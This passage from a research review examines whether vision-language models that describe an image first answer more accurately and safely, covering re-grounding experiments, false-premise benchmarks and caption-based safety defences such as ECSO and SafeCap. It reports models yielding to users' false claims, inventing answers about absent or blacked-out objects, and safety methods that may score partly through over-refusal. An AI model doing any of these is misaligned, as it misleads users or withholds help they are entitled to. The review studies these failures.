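| Change in accuracy | | −12.6 |

When Molmo-7B-D described the image first, the relations it wrote were true more often than its direct answers were correct, so grading the descriptions alone would have suggested an improvement. But its accuracy fell by about 13 points, because it drew the wrong conclusion from one in five of its true sentences.

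The calculation covers the 88.1% of questions for which the model wrote a relation (by coincidence, the same figure as D). On the other 11.9%, the model's accuracy fell by about 18 points, which brings the loss across all 1,600 questions to 13.1 points. The formula can't explain the drop on that 11.9%, because those questions have no written relation for the model to follow or ignore.

InternVL3-8B had the opposite problem on drawings where the front shape was larger. It answered 92% correctly when asked directly but wrote a true relation for only 64%, and its accuracy after reasoning fell accordingly. When asked about depth in natural photos, the models nearly always gave answers that matched what they had written. The difference W − D alone came within 1.3 points of the actual change in accuracy on average, and it was negative in 11 of 13 comparisons.

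The formula can't predict the change in accuracy in advance, because calculating W requires reading what the model wrote and checking it against the correct answer. Zhang found a correlation of 0.93 between W − D and the change in accuracy, but this close fit is partly automatic because D appears on both sides of the comparison. Shuffling the values of W between models still gave a correlation of 0.72. The formula is most useful for telling a bad description from a bad conclusion, which need different remedies.

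In the hypothetical example of 100 bench photos, re-grounding on half of the bad descriptions gives an a_F of 50%. But a model can go against a false sentence without checking the image. Molmo-7B-D went against 29% of its false relations, yet its answers barely changed when Zhang swapped the image. It probably misapplied false relations much as it misapplied true ones, and was sometimes right by luck. A low a_F is evidence of re-grounding only if swapping the image also changes the answer.

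### Asking for a description or a structured record

Most of these experiments used chain of thought, but Zhang also tested describing first. The model described the layout of the picture, including the objects' size, position and overlap, before it received the question. The table compares the two procedures on the cue-factorial set.

| Model | Direct accuracy | Change after describing first | Change after chain of thought |
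|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96.3% | −3.7 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 88.7% | −10.1 | −1.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 88.2% | −14.9 | −13.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9% | −7.1 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 64.2% | +6.2 | +11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 61.7% | −1.6 | −5.6 |

Describing first lowered accuracy in all four models that could already do the task fairly well. Its effects on the other two models were not statistically significant. Hiding the question didn't prevent the drop. However, these questions contained no false claims, so the test couldn't show any benefit from keeping such claims out of the description.

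Of the checkable descriptions that preceded wrong answers, 36 of 37 by Qwen3-VL-8B contained a false depth relation, compared with 2 of 37 by Molmo-7B-D. Molmo-7B-D's errors were concentrated on questions that used "behind", which again suggests that it had trouble drawing conclusions. A plainer request to list objects, shapes, colours and positions also made both models rely less on the overlap when they answered.

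More specific instructions still left average accuracy below direct answering. One prompt told the model to look at where the shapes overlapped and say which outline was complete, since that shape must be in front. Average accuracy on the cue-factorial set was 4.2 or 4.5 points below direct answering, depending on where Zhang placed the instruction. Similar instructions for natural images lowered accuracy by 2.1 or 4.4 points. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell 27 points with one version because it kept writing that the shape in the question had a complete outline.

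Zhang had seven models fill in a form instead of reasoning in free prose. The form asked for the name and location of each object, which one was partly hidden and which was in front. The models completed it in a valid format at least 97% of the time. On drawings where the front shape was larger, the form reversed much of the harm from free reasoning, but the models still averaged about 3 points below direct answering. On drawings where size didn't help identify the front shape, they averaged about 2 points below, and the entry for the front object was correct only 50–73% of the time despite the valid format.

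Zhang also tried a filter that rewrote any sentence that moved the model away from its direct answer. The filter recovered 10–22 points where reasoning had done significant harm, but never significantly outperformed direct answering. It also undid most of the corrections that reasoning had made, because it used the direct answer as the standard.

### Six closed models

Zhang tested the six closed models on drawings made difficult with blur, low contrast and very thin overlaps. Writing a description first changed their accuracy by no more than about 2 points, because the relations they described were about as accurate as their direct answers. Given a plain grey image, five of the six replied at least 99% of the time that the shapes were missing, unlike the open models that invented scenes in the tests by Kancheti and colleagues.

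A model that describes an image accurately may not check the image again before answering, so Zhang repeated the swap test. Each model first wrote about one drawing. It then received its own text, without the conclusion, and either the same drawing or one with the other shape in front. It had to answer with a letter. For comparison, the models also wrote new text for each image.

| Model | Image effect, new text for each image | Image effect, own text held fixed | Hidden reasoning while answering about the swapped image |
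|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 | On every call |
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | On 145 of 150 calls |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 95.3 | 92.0 | Not reported |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.0 | 1.3 | Switched off |
| HY4 | 44.0 | 4.1 | Switched off, with some exceptions |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.3 | 2.7 | Switched off |

When the image contradicted their own text, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the image about as strongly as if they had written nothing beforehand. The other three stuck to what they had written, much like the open models.

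Zhang had switched off reasoning for the three models that locked in, while at least two of the three that re-grounded reasoned before choosing a letter. Reasoning at the answer step may explain this split by letting a model check its text, but the split may also have some other cause.

Results from the few calls without reasoning are mixed. GPT-6-Astra gave the same answer to both images in all five difficult pairs where it didn't reason. On the easier cue-factorial set, it followed the image in all 59 such pairs. The model itself determined when to reason, so these pairs weren't random samples. A clearer test would hold the text fixed and switch reasoning on and off in the same model.

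Re-grounding also didn't correct mistakes already in the text. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a false relation for 17 of the 150 difficult questions. On those questions its image effect was −52.9, compared with +90.2 on the other 133. A negative effect means it gave the correct answer for the original drawing more often when shown the swapped drawing than when shown the original. It responded to the change of image but probably misread both versions, so a second look repeated the original mistake.

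This limits the protection re-grounding can offer. Another look might catch a can of drain cleaner that the model overlooked because it was writing quickly, but if the model can't recognise the can in that photo, checking the image again will only confirm the wrong description.

### Training a model to re-ground

Zhang ran a pilot to see whether an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, could learn to re-ground. The 5,040 training examples were based on newly drawn scenes. Each included an image and text the model had written earlier, and the correct answer always depended on the image. Training changed only a small set of added parameters and rewarded only the final letter, so it did not directly reward better descriptions.

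In one version, each text came with the image it described. The text was still wrong in 13% of examples, which gave the model some reason to check. In the other version, each text appeared once with its own image and once with a swapped image, so it contradicted the image about half the time.

| Measure | Before training | Texts with their own images | Texts with both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect, mirrored photos, text held fixed | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
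| Image effect, pasted objects, text held fixed | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Direct accuracy, 4,015 natural images | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| Change in accuracy after chain of thought | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Answers that follow the text when the photo is grey (left/right questions) | 100% | 95.9% | 57.1% |

Both versions restored most of the image's influence on mirrored photos and removed the loss from chain of thought. On grey images, the version in which each text came with its own image did better. The text is the only evidence about the original photo when the image is grey, and that version still used it. The version with swapped images had partly learned to discount text in general.

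Training also made the model lose some answers it had previously got right. On a separate set of natural images, the model had answered 469 questions correctly both directly and after reasoning. When it answered from its original texts, it got 98.9% of these right before training, 96.2% after training with matching images and 92.8% after training with both kinds. Training didn't improve direct accuracy on that set.

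The pilot tested a single model, whose training included mirrored drawings and the same question format as the mirrored photos. The transfer from drawings to photos is encouraging, but near-complete success on left-right questions doesn't imply that the model would re-ground on an unfamiliar type of question. Its smaller gain on pasted objects is probably a better guide to how it would do there.

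### What questions with two answers leave out

Questions with two possible answers make these experiments precise, because one false sentence about which shape is in front points directly to the wrong answer. A single descriptive sentence rarely decides a safety question. For example, "The bottle stands to the left of the can" may be true, but it doesn't determine whether the model should suggest mixtures.

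The experiments provide even less evidence about omissions. A description that leaves out the can of drain cleaner contains no false relation for the model to follow. Zhang's formula handles such a case only as an item without a written relation. Testing whether models correct something they got wrong doesn't show whether they return to the image to look for something they never mentioned.

It is also uncertain how far text lock-in extends beyond spatial relations. Zhong and colleagues found that planted mistakes about objects and their properties misled models more than mistakes about relations, but they tested much older models. Many open models also describe spatial relations poorly, so W may be higher for a large, familiar object such as a red can.

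Researchers could adapt the swap test to safety. A model would describe the harmless bench with its sealed bottle of distilled water, and researchers would then keep that description but replace the photo with the one showing drain cleaner. A model that re-grounds in the new photo should withdraw its offer to help. The reverse swap would show whether it also stops refusing when the hazard disappears.

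## Tests with a false claim in the user's message

Describing the image first could help a model reject a user's false claim, or it could give the model more chances to build on the claim. The outcome may depend on whether the model reads the claim before it starts the description.

### The newspaper and the magazine

Wang and colleagues designed PVFH-Bench to trace how a model that can recognise an object ends up describing one that isn't there. For each of 258 photographs, they had a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-Plus, name one object that was clearly visible and a similar-looking one that was absent, such as a newspaper and a magazine.

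Each photo came with four questions. Two asked directly whether an object was in the image, and two asked about the position or relative size of an absent object, as in "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" Neither option is right, so a model had to reject the premise or decline to choose. Wang and colleagues tested ten models without reasoning and compared five of them with their reasoning versions. The table gives the averages for those five.

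| Question | Correct response | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is an absent object that resembles nothing in particular? | Reject the premise | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Where is the magazine? | Reject the premise | 60.9% | 40.2% |

Reasoning made little difference to accuracy on the direct questions, but lowered it by about 21 points (from 60.93% to 40.16%) when the question presupposed the magazine. All five models got worse on the magazine question, with the largest drop in Qwen3.5-Plus, from 74.8% to 36.8%. Loftus found a similar contrast between direct questions and presuppositions in human witnesses.

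In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the magazine question, the same model had correctly denied that the object was there when asked directly, so most of these mistakes weren't simple failures to recognise the object. Wang and colleagues had an AI judge sort the reasoning behind these errors. Most often, the model had used the real object as evidence for the absent one. In the newspaper example, Qwen3.5-Plus first wrote that the paper looked like "a newspaper or a large magazine", then worked out where "the magazine" was and answered that it was in the lower half.

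In another example, the user asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, but the image contained no licence plate. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that it was confident there was no plate, then added, "But I have to answer the question." It considered which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for a plate, and replied that the plate was to the right.

These two failures need different remedies. A more careful description might have established that the paper was a newspaper. In the licence-plate case, the model had already made the right observation, but it treated the user's question as an order to pick a side. One remedy is to train models to check the premise, and *Judge Before Answer* (2025) describes a way to make training examples for this. One model writes a caption about a true detail, another replaces that detail with a false one and writes a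 question that assumes it, and the training answer points out the mistake.

Wang and colleagues also measured attention to the real object in 50 pairs of questions. While the models generated their final answers, attention per token to that part of the image was 17% higher after the magazine question than after the direct one. So the models were probably still using visual information from the newspaper. They may have called it a magazine despite attending to it, although attention is only weak evidence of what influences an answer. Two models with adjustable reasoning effort didn't consistently improve as the effort rose.

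Some of the 21-point loss could come from grading. An AI judge graded all the replies, and a stricter one later regraded only those written without reasoning. The stricter judge gave less credit to replies that denied the object was there but still stated a position for it. Under its grades, the five models average 56.4% without reasoning on the magazine question. That is 16 points above their score with reasoning under the first judge, so grading doesn't explain most of the loss. Two of the five comparisons involve separately trained reasoning models, which may differ from the originals in other ways.

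PVFH-Bench tests reasoning by models that have already read the question, and none of its prompts ask the model to describe the photo first. Its results are a reason for caution about having a model write after it has read a false premise, but they don't measure the effect of a neutral description written before the model reads the premise.

### When reasoning helps with a false premise

Reasoning doesn't always hurt. *MMOOC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 41,000 questions, including some that can't be answered from the image and some that can, despite a misleading remark. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a prompt that encouraged refusal improved responses to unanswerable questions but lowered scores on answerable ones, probably because the model refused too often. A chain-of-thought prompt gave a better balance.

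The form of the question may partly explain why this result differs from PVFH-Bench's. On questions with a false assumption about the image, 17 of the 18 models that Zhu and colleagues tested scored higher with open questions than with multiple-choice ones. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 86 out of 100 on the open questions and 22 on the multiple-choice ones, where the score averages how often a model refuses correctly and how well it explains itself. The questions about the magazine's position also offer a choice between wrong options. Asking "What can I mix with it?" leaves more room for a correction than asking whether to add bleach or vinegar.

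### Answering questions about a blank image

The licence-plate reply raises the question of how often a model detects that something is missing and answers anyway. Hong and Quan (2026) studied an extreme case in *To See or To Please*. They gave nine open models 1,000 questions about photographs and replaced each photo with a black image. The user made no false claim, but the questions still assumed there was something to see.

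For each reply, Hong and Quan first checked whether the black image made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable. If so, they checked whether it also changed the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. They then checked whether the model answered or refused.

In 47.8% of the 9,000 cases, the model showed signs of registering the black image, the image noticeably changed the answer's probabilities, and the model refused or pointed out the problem. In another 28.1%, the black image had both effects, but the model still gave an answer about the missing photo. Hong and Quan call this visual sycophancy, although they note that nobody was pressuring the model. The black image hardly changed the answer's probabilities in 18.6% of cases, and the model showed little sign of registering it in the other 5.6%.

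Pixtral-12B detected the black image but answered anyway in 71.8% of cases, compared with 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The failure is also hard to spot from the replies. Two people who read a sample agreed on how to classify 25 replies from the 28.1% group, and 20 of those gave no hint that the image was blank.

These figures come from a revised version that withdraws some striking claims. Earlier versions put visual sycophancy at 75.9% and found no refusals at all. The mistake came from a score that compared two average log-probabilities per token:

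$$\text{CS} = S(r \mid \text{black image}, q) - S(a \mid \text{black image}, q)$$

Here *r* is the model's own reply to the question *q*, and *a* is a refusal sentence that the researchers wrote. They had counted every positive score as an invented answer, but a model nearly always gives its own reply a higher probability than a sentence someone else wrote, even when that reply is a refusal. The score was positive in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that passed the first two checks, and 4,299 of those replies were refusals.

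Hong and Quan now classify each reply by what it says. They have withdrawn the claims that visual sycophancy dominates and that models no longer refuse. After the correction, more accurate models show less visual sycophancy instead of more (a rank correlation of −0.65 instead of +0.60). Larger models within the same generation still answered despite the black image more often, though the numbers are smaller than before. The rate rose with model size from 25.5% to 40.1% in Qwen2.5-VL and from 34.3% to 48.0% in Llama 3.2.

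A black image is easier to notice than a missing magazine, and a model can sometimes answer correctly without a picture, for example when asked what colour a banana is. Hong and Quan also didn't compare direct answers with answers after a description. The closest evidence on that is the grey-image test by Kancheti and colleagues, in which a chain-of-thought prompt made Qwen2.5-VL-7B less likely to say that it couldn't tell.

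### A claim with the question or after the answer

The questions in PVFH-Bench only imply a false claim. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) had the user state a wrong answer outright. They drew 462 questions from four datasets: 62 about clock faces, 150 yes-or-no questions about pathology images, 150 maths problems with figures and 100 questions that test for racial stereotypes in photos of people. They prepared a wrong answer for each question, such as "no" when the correct answer about a pathology image was "yes".

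They tested five reasoning models, and for each one kept only the questions it answered correctly when nobody made a claim. The user then gave the wrong answer in one of five ways:

- as a plain statement ("The answer is no")
- as a belief
- with absolute conviction
- as an expert
- as the view of everyone the user had consulted

Two AI judges decided whether the model's reasoning and final answer accepted the false claim, and a third settled disagreements. Three of the researchers also labelled 200 responses, and the AI verdicts matched the researchers' labels about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other.

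The plain statement was the most effective. When the claim came with the question, models yielded to a plain statement 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 24.0% for a claim made with absolute conviction. The plain statement still had the highest average when Islam and colleagues tried other wordings. "The answer is no" may look like part of the task rather than someone's opinion when it comes straight after a question. A user who mentions in passing that a bottle is harmless may therefore influence a model more than one who insists that it is.

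A false claim can also change the model's description of the image. On the clock questions, when a model's reasoning shifted toward the user's claim, the shift nearly always began in that description. The model gave a different position for the hands, rather than reading them correctly and then deferring to the user. This part of the analysis is exploratory, because even the human labellers often disagreed about where a shift began.

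Islam and colleagues presented each claim in two settings. In one, the claim came in the same message as the question. In the other, the model first answered the question, and the claim came in a second message, with the model's own reasoning and answer still in its input. The table shows how often the final answer followed the claim in each setting, starting with the same-message setting.

| Model | All questions | Maths with figures | Pathology images |
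|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 43.4% → 44.0% | 54.8% → 33.1% | 60.7% → 85.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 40.1% → 51.2% | 44.5% → 52.0% | 72.1% → 95.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 17.0% → 23.6% | 23.3% → 12.5% | 25.7% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4 | 59.6% → 54.5% | 46.1% → 38.8% | 80.3% → 85.8% |
| Grok-4.2-Reasoning | 36.9% → 10.8% | 29.8% → 6.6% | 74.3% → 26.5% |

Grok-4.2-Reasoning yielded to the user's false claim much less often when it had already answered (10.78%, down from 36.87%), while Claude-Sonnet-4.6 yielded more often (51.23%, up from 40.07%). GPT-5.4-Mini's average hardly changed because it yielded much less on maths but much more on pathology. Four of the five models yielded less on maths after answering first, and four yielded more on pathology. A written calculation gives a model steps to check the user's claim against, while a yes-or-no reading of a pathology image gives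 it much less to check.

The effect of putting the claim second also depended on its wording. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 yielded to the plain statement 60.4% of the time in both settings. When the claim came second, the model's rate of yielding rose from 14.4% to 42.1% for claims made with absolute conviction and fell from 52.3% to 42.8% for claims from an expert.

The settings differ in more than the order of events. In a second message, "The answer is no" contradicts the answer the model has just given. People often reply like that when an answer is wrong, so the model has some evidence that its answer was wrong. On the other hand, the model has already given an answer, not just a description of the image, so it might keep that answer to stay consistent. It also has two chances to reason about the image.

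The choice of questions also limits the results. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly without a false claim, so its earlier text was a sound basis for rejecting the claim. A model that had misread the pathology image might have kept its wrong answer just as firmly. The user was also always wrong, so a model that ignored all the user's claims would have had a perfect score.

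### Putting the original reasoning back

When a model gave in to the false claim, it nearly always did so in both its reasoning and its answer, but this doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the answer. To test this, Islam and colleagues took the questions on which a model had given in to all five versions of the claim and replaced its reasoning with what it had written when there was no claim. They left the image and the claim in place and had the model write only a final answer. This editing was possible with three of the models.

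On the maths problems, 79.2% of the 144 wrong answers became correct. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Grok-4.2-Reasoning corrected nearly all of theirs (96% and 94%), while GPT-5.4-Mini corrected half. On the pathology images, only 31.4% of 102 wrong answers became correct. The plain statement was again the hardest to resist. Across both datasets, the models corrected 40% of the wrong answers that followed it, compared with 62–67% for the other wordings.

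The maths result is good evidence that text written before a false claim can protect an answer from it. But the restored reasoning was always correct, and it may have included the solution for the model to copy. Text lock-in would produce the same recovery even if the model didn't use the image again. If the reasoning were wrong, lock-in would make the model repeat the mistake, much as planted false captions did in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

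The pathology result is more worrying for safety. In more than two thirds of those cases, the model agreed with the user's false claim even though its own correct reasoning was already in the context. Deciding whether an unlabelled liquid is harmless is probably more like reading a pathology image than solving a geometry problem, because few written steps lead to the answer.

### A description that hasn't seen the false text

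The claim still came before the restored reasoning in the model's input, and that reasoning was an attempt to answer the question rather than a description of the image. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, came closer to testing a description that records the evidence before the model reads the claim. They used 499 AI-generated images of scenes that defy common sense. For each image, another model wrote a question and a false sentence supporting what people would normally expect.

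The simplest procedure gave the model the image, the question and the false sentence together. The other two had two steps. The model first described the image, with the false sentence in view in one procedure and not in the other. In a second call, it received the question, the false sentence and its description, but not the image. It was instructed to favour the description when the description was confident and contradicted the sentence.

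| Model | Everything at once | Account written with the false sentence in view | Account written without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the model saw the false sentence while describing the image. Hiding the sentence raised accuracy by 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and by 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models, but lowered it by 5.2 points for Kimi-K2.5. Even for GPT-5.1, most of the improvement over the simplest procedure came with the two-step procedure and its instructions, not from hiding the sentence.

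Describing the image first wasn't enough by itself. When Lai and Huang had GPT-5.1 simply describe the image and then answer, it scored 24.5% in a single call and 11.8% in two calls. The order of the steps matters less than how the model handles conflicts between its description and the text.

The benefit also depended on the source of the false text. When GPT-4o wrote new false sentences for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% with everything given at once, compared with 7.9% on the full set. Describing the image first, without the false sentence, still raised GPT-5.1's score to 85.0%. The other three models scored 4 to 16 points higher with everything given at once than with the description first.

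Some of the scores are hard to interpret as resistance to false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 8.6% of the original questions correctly from the image alone, but 52.3% when it also had the false sentence. A false sentence shouldn't help unless it indicates what the question is about. Adding a true sentence lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 17.8%. Lai and Huang acknowledge that nobody separately checked whether the true sentences were valid, so flaws in the material may explain part of these results.

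The model also knew the question when it wrote its description, so the description was not neutral. It then had to answer from that description alone, without looking at the image again. The false sentence was background text rather than something the user insisted on. In Zhang's test of describing first, the model described the image without seeing the question and still had the image when it answered, but the test included no false claims.

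There appears to be no published experiment in which a model describes an image before seeing the question, then receives a false claim from the user and answers with the image still available. It is therefore unclear whether describing the image first protects a model from a misleading user.

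## Safety benchmarks run with and without a description

A safety benchmark scores a model's response to an image and a request, so it is closer to the workbench case than a question about which shape is in front. In most of these tests, a judge, usually another AI model, checks whether the reply gives harmful help. A refusal counts as safe even if the model never detected the hazard, so a higher safety score doesn't prove that a description improved grounding.

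### Why an image can weaken a refusal

Gou and colleagues separated the effect of having an image from the effect of what it shows. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests, each with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer. Four of the five models they tested gave harmless replies only about 20% of the time with the picture, but all five did so nearly 100% of the time without it.

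The pictures contained no hazard, so the models weren't failing to recognise one. The result fits the suggestion that the image itself weakens the refusal, although this experiment measured only the models' replies, not their internal representations.

The models could still recognise harm in a finished reply. Gou and colleagues showed them 1,000 replies by LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of which were harmful. Two of the models classified more than 95% correctly, and removing the image made little difference. An image apparently interferes more with refusing than with judging whether an answer is harmful.

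### Replacing the image with a caption

Their method, ECSO ("Eyes Closed, Safety On"), uses this ability and needs no training. The model answers again, from a caption instead of the image, only if it judges its first answer harmful. The prompt for the second answer also instructs the model to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way".

Gou and colleagues tested ECSO on MM-SafetyBench, where the request's text is usually harmless and the image supplies the harmful topic. The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies that were harmless, averaged over eight topics.

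| What the picture contains | Direct answering | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| A generated scene | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Written words | 48.1% | 90.3% |
| A generated scene with written words | 48.8% | 86.4% |

The paper reports lower averages for direct answering with written words (31.7% and 32.1%), but these don't match its scores for individual topics or its stated gains. The researchers left out five other topics because even text-only models handled them badly, so there was no learned refusal for a caption to restore.

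Some of ECSO's gain comes from the instruction to be harmless. When Gou and colleagues put the harmful topic into plain text, with no picture and no such instruction, 81.9% of replies were harmless. ECSO's rate was higher with all three kinds of picture, which the researchers attribute to the instruction.

Another test gave the model the image along with the caption, so that it described the image first and then answered with the image still in view. On VLSafe, 85.6% of replies were harmless, compared with 91.8% for the caption alone and about 20% for direct answering, so most of the improvement remained. Restoring the image caused a larger drop on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture. Removing the image therefore seems to matter most when the image itself contains the harmful request.

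Removing the image also discards detail. In one example, a caption written without reference to the question omitted where two elephants were standing, and the model then answered a question about them wrongly. ECSO barely changed scores on ordinary visual questions because it rarely removed the image. The models wrongly judged their own replies harmful on fewer than 5% of these questions.

In *ReFrame*, Jiang, Rong and colleagues (2026) applied ECSO to GPT-4.1, and the model's accuracy fell from 35% to 5% on maths questions with images, from 33% to 7% on physics and from 45% to 7% on computer science. A drop of 30 points means that at least 30% of the answers changed, so this version of ECSO must have replaced the image far more often than the original did. Newer models also have less need for this kind of protection on MM-SafetyBench, where GPT-4.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash scored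 between 95 and 98 out of 100 for safety without any defence.

### Three procedures on the same safety tests

Ma and colleagues' SafeCap study compared answering directly, describing the image first, and answering from a caption alone on five safety benchmarks. MM-SafetyBench and VLSBench pair harmless-looking requests with images that make them dangerous. FigStep presents harmful requests as images of text, and in MIS-Test the danger comes from combining several images. MSSBench also credits a model for answering safe requests. Six further tests measured ordinary visual ability.

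The models were Qwen3.5 with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, each in an instruction-tuned and a base version. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests and usually to refuse some of them. The table gives average scores before any SafeCap training, with safety first and visual ability second.

| Model | Direct answering | Describing first | Caption-only answering |
|---|---|---|---|
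| 2B, instruction-tuned | 51.22 / 48.52 | 41.99 / 45.59 | 38.74 / 37.41 |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 57.00 / 56.43 | 50.43 / 51.98 | 39.37 / 46.57 |
| 2B, base | 35.04 / 46.15 | 41.72 / 38.98 | 38.84 / 40.71 |
| 4B, base | 38.31 / 53.34 | 40.43 / 53.13 | 42.80 / 44.29 |

Describing the image first lowered the two instruction-tuned models' safety averages by 9.2 and 6.6 points and raised the two base models' averages by 6.7 and 2.1 points. It lowered visual ability in all four models, though hardly at all in the 4B base model.

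VLSBench accounts for about half of the safety loss in the 2B instruction-tuned model and two thirds of it in the 4B one, whose score on that test fell from 78.05 to 56.36. This is surprising because a model has to infer the danger in VLSBench from the picture. Describing the picture first should have helped here if putting a hazard into words restores refusals learned from text. The captions may have left the hazard out, or the models may have described it and then complied anyway, but the scores don't show which.

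The prompt may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues used each test's own wording unchanged when they asked for a direct answer, but when they asked for a description first, they added an instruction that began "You are a helpful assistant" and required an answer after the caption. That instruction could encourage a model to comply whatever its caption contained. A control with the same instruction but no caption would have shown whether it did.

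The 2B base model's gain from describing the image first is partly an artefact. Its FigStep score rose from 32.40 to 50.20, but the model had often just described a blank list in the picture without attempting the harmful request. Ma and colleagues noticed this when training appeared to make the model less safe on FigStep. Among 500 matched examples, 81 replies went from safe to harmful after training, and 66 of those had originally only described the blank list. Without FigStep, the model's gain from describing first shrinks from 6.7 to 3.9 points.

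The caption-only answers, which came from the text-only model Qwen3-4B, were much less safe than the instruction-tuned models' direct answers but safer than the base models' direct answers. Part of the improvement over the base models may come from having a different model, with its own safety training, make the decision. Replacing Qwen3-4B with the larger Qwen3-14B, while keeping the same set of captions from a trained model, raised the safety average from 39.62 to 44.34.

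### Rewards for the caption and the answer

Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train each model to describe the image first. For every image and request, the model wrote eight replies, and training made the better-scoring ones more probable. The score combined rewards for following the format, for the answer and for the caption, with the answer counting twice as much as either of the others.

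A judge model gave each answer a usefulness score u and a risk score h, both from 0 to 5. The answer reward was:

$$R_{\text{answer}} = u \times 0.35^{\,h}$$

Each point of risk removes 65% of the remaining reward. A safe reply with useful advice might have u = 4 and h = 0, for a reward of 4. Detailed dangerous instructions with u = 5 and h = 5 would earn about 0.03. A refusal that doesn't engage with the request has u = 0 and earns nothing, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

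Under this formula, a fully harmful answer can earn 0.03 while a bare refusal earns nothing. Training subtracts the average reward of the eight replies from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If a group contained only bare refusals and fully harmful answers with these scores, training would slightly favor the harmful ones. Such groups were probably rare, since the models' safety rose overall.

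The caption reward depended on a second answer. A text-only model read the caption and the request, without the image, and wrote its own reply. A judge then compared the two replies and set g to 1 if both recognised a risk, or if neither did and neither gave unsafe advice. Otherwise g was 0. Another judge scored the caption's detail, u(c), from 0 to 5:

$$R_{\text{caption}} = g \times u(c)$$

The judge scored the caption without seeing the image. It was instructed to ignore factual correctness and consider only how much the caption covered, such as objects, colours, positions and visible text. A caption with an invented skull-and-crossbones sticker could therefore receive as high a reward as an accurate one if both replies treated the scene as dangerous. The reward favours detailed captions that lead to consistent decisions, even if they are not grounded in the image.

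Ma and colleagues chose this design because a judge with access to the image might misread it and make the reward unreliable. They read outputs throughout training and saw no systematic hallucination, but this check didn't produce an error rate.

### What training gained over direct answering

Training raised the average safety score of all four models when they described the image first. A developer deciding whether to adopt the procedure also needs to compare it with the untrained model answering directly.

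| Model | Untrained, direct | Untrained, describing first | Trained, describing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, instruction-tuned | 51.22 | 41.99 | 45.98 |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 57.00 | 50.43 | 57.06 |
| 2B, base | 35.04 | 41.72 | 45.40 |
| 4B, base | 38.31 | 40.43 | 59.39 |

For the 2B instruction-tuned model, training recovered less than half of the points lost by describing first. For the 4B one, it recovered all of them, which brought the score level with direct answering before training. That tie depends on FigStep, where the model scored 85.40 when describing first after training and 63.80 when answering directly before it. On the other four tests, describing first after training averaged 49.97, compared with 55.30 for direct answering before it.

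The base models improved far more. The 4B base model rose 21 points above its untrained direct score, and its final average was the highest of all. The gain is unlikely to be luck in a single training run, since three shorter runs averaged 50.83 with a standard deviation of 1.14. After training on the same data with two standard methods, the model scored only 43.19 and 41.36 when it described the image first.

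Describing first still seems to matter after training. When the trained 4B base model answered directly, it scored 50.77, more than 8 points below its score with a description. But it was trained only to describe the image before answering, so the comparison favours describing first. A fairer test would also train a copy of the model to answer directly, with the same answer reward.

### Better grounding or more refusal

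MSSBench gives credit both for refusing unsafe requests and for answering safe ones, so scores should have risen if training had taught the models to tell dangerous scenes from harmless ones. With a description first, the 2B base model gained 3.3 points and the 2B instruction-tuned model gained 0.5, but the 4B instruction-tuned model lost 0.9. The 4B base model fell from 52.91 to 49.29, even though its safety average rose by 19 points.

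After training, all four scores were between 49 and 53. If about half of the requests in the test are safe, a model could score about 50 by refusing everything or by refusing nothing. MSSBench therefore provides little evidence that the models learned to distinguish the two kinds of scene.

Ma and colleagues also counted refusals under two versions of the reward. A model trained with the version described above refused 55.2% of FigStep requests and 21.7% of VLSBench requests. A model trained with a simpler version, which subtracted risk from usefulness, refused 63.4% and 29.6%. The simpler version raised the safety average for describing first by another 5 points but lowered visual ability. Ma and colleagues conclude that a reward focused on risk may improve safety scores partly by making the model refuse more. Both counts came from trained models, so they don't show how much of the main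 improvement came from refusal.

The trained model refused fewer than 1% of requests in two tests of ordinary visual ability, so it does not refuse everything. But few requests in those tests sound dangerous. A model might answer those tests normally and still refuse to help with a sealed bottle of distilled water because the user mentioned mixing it with something.

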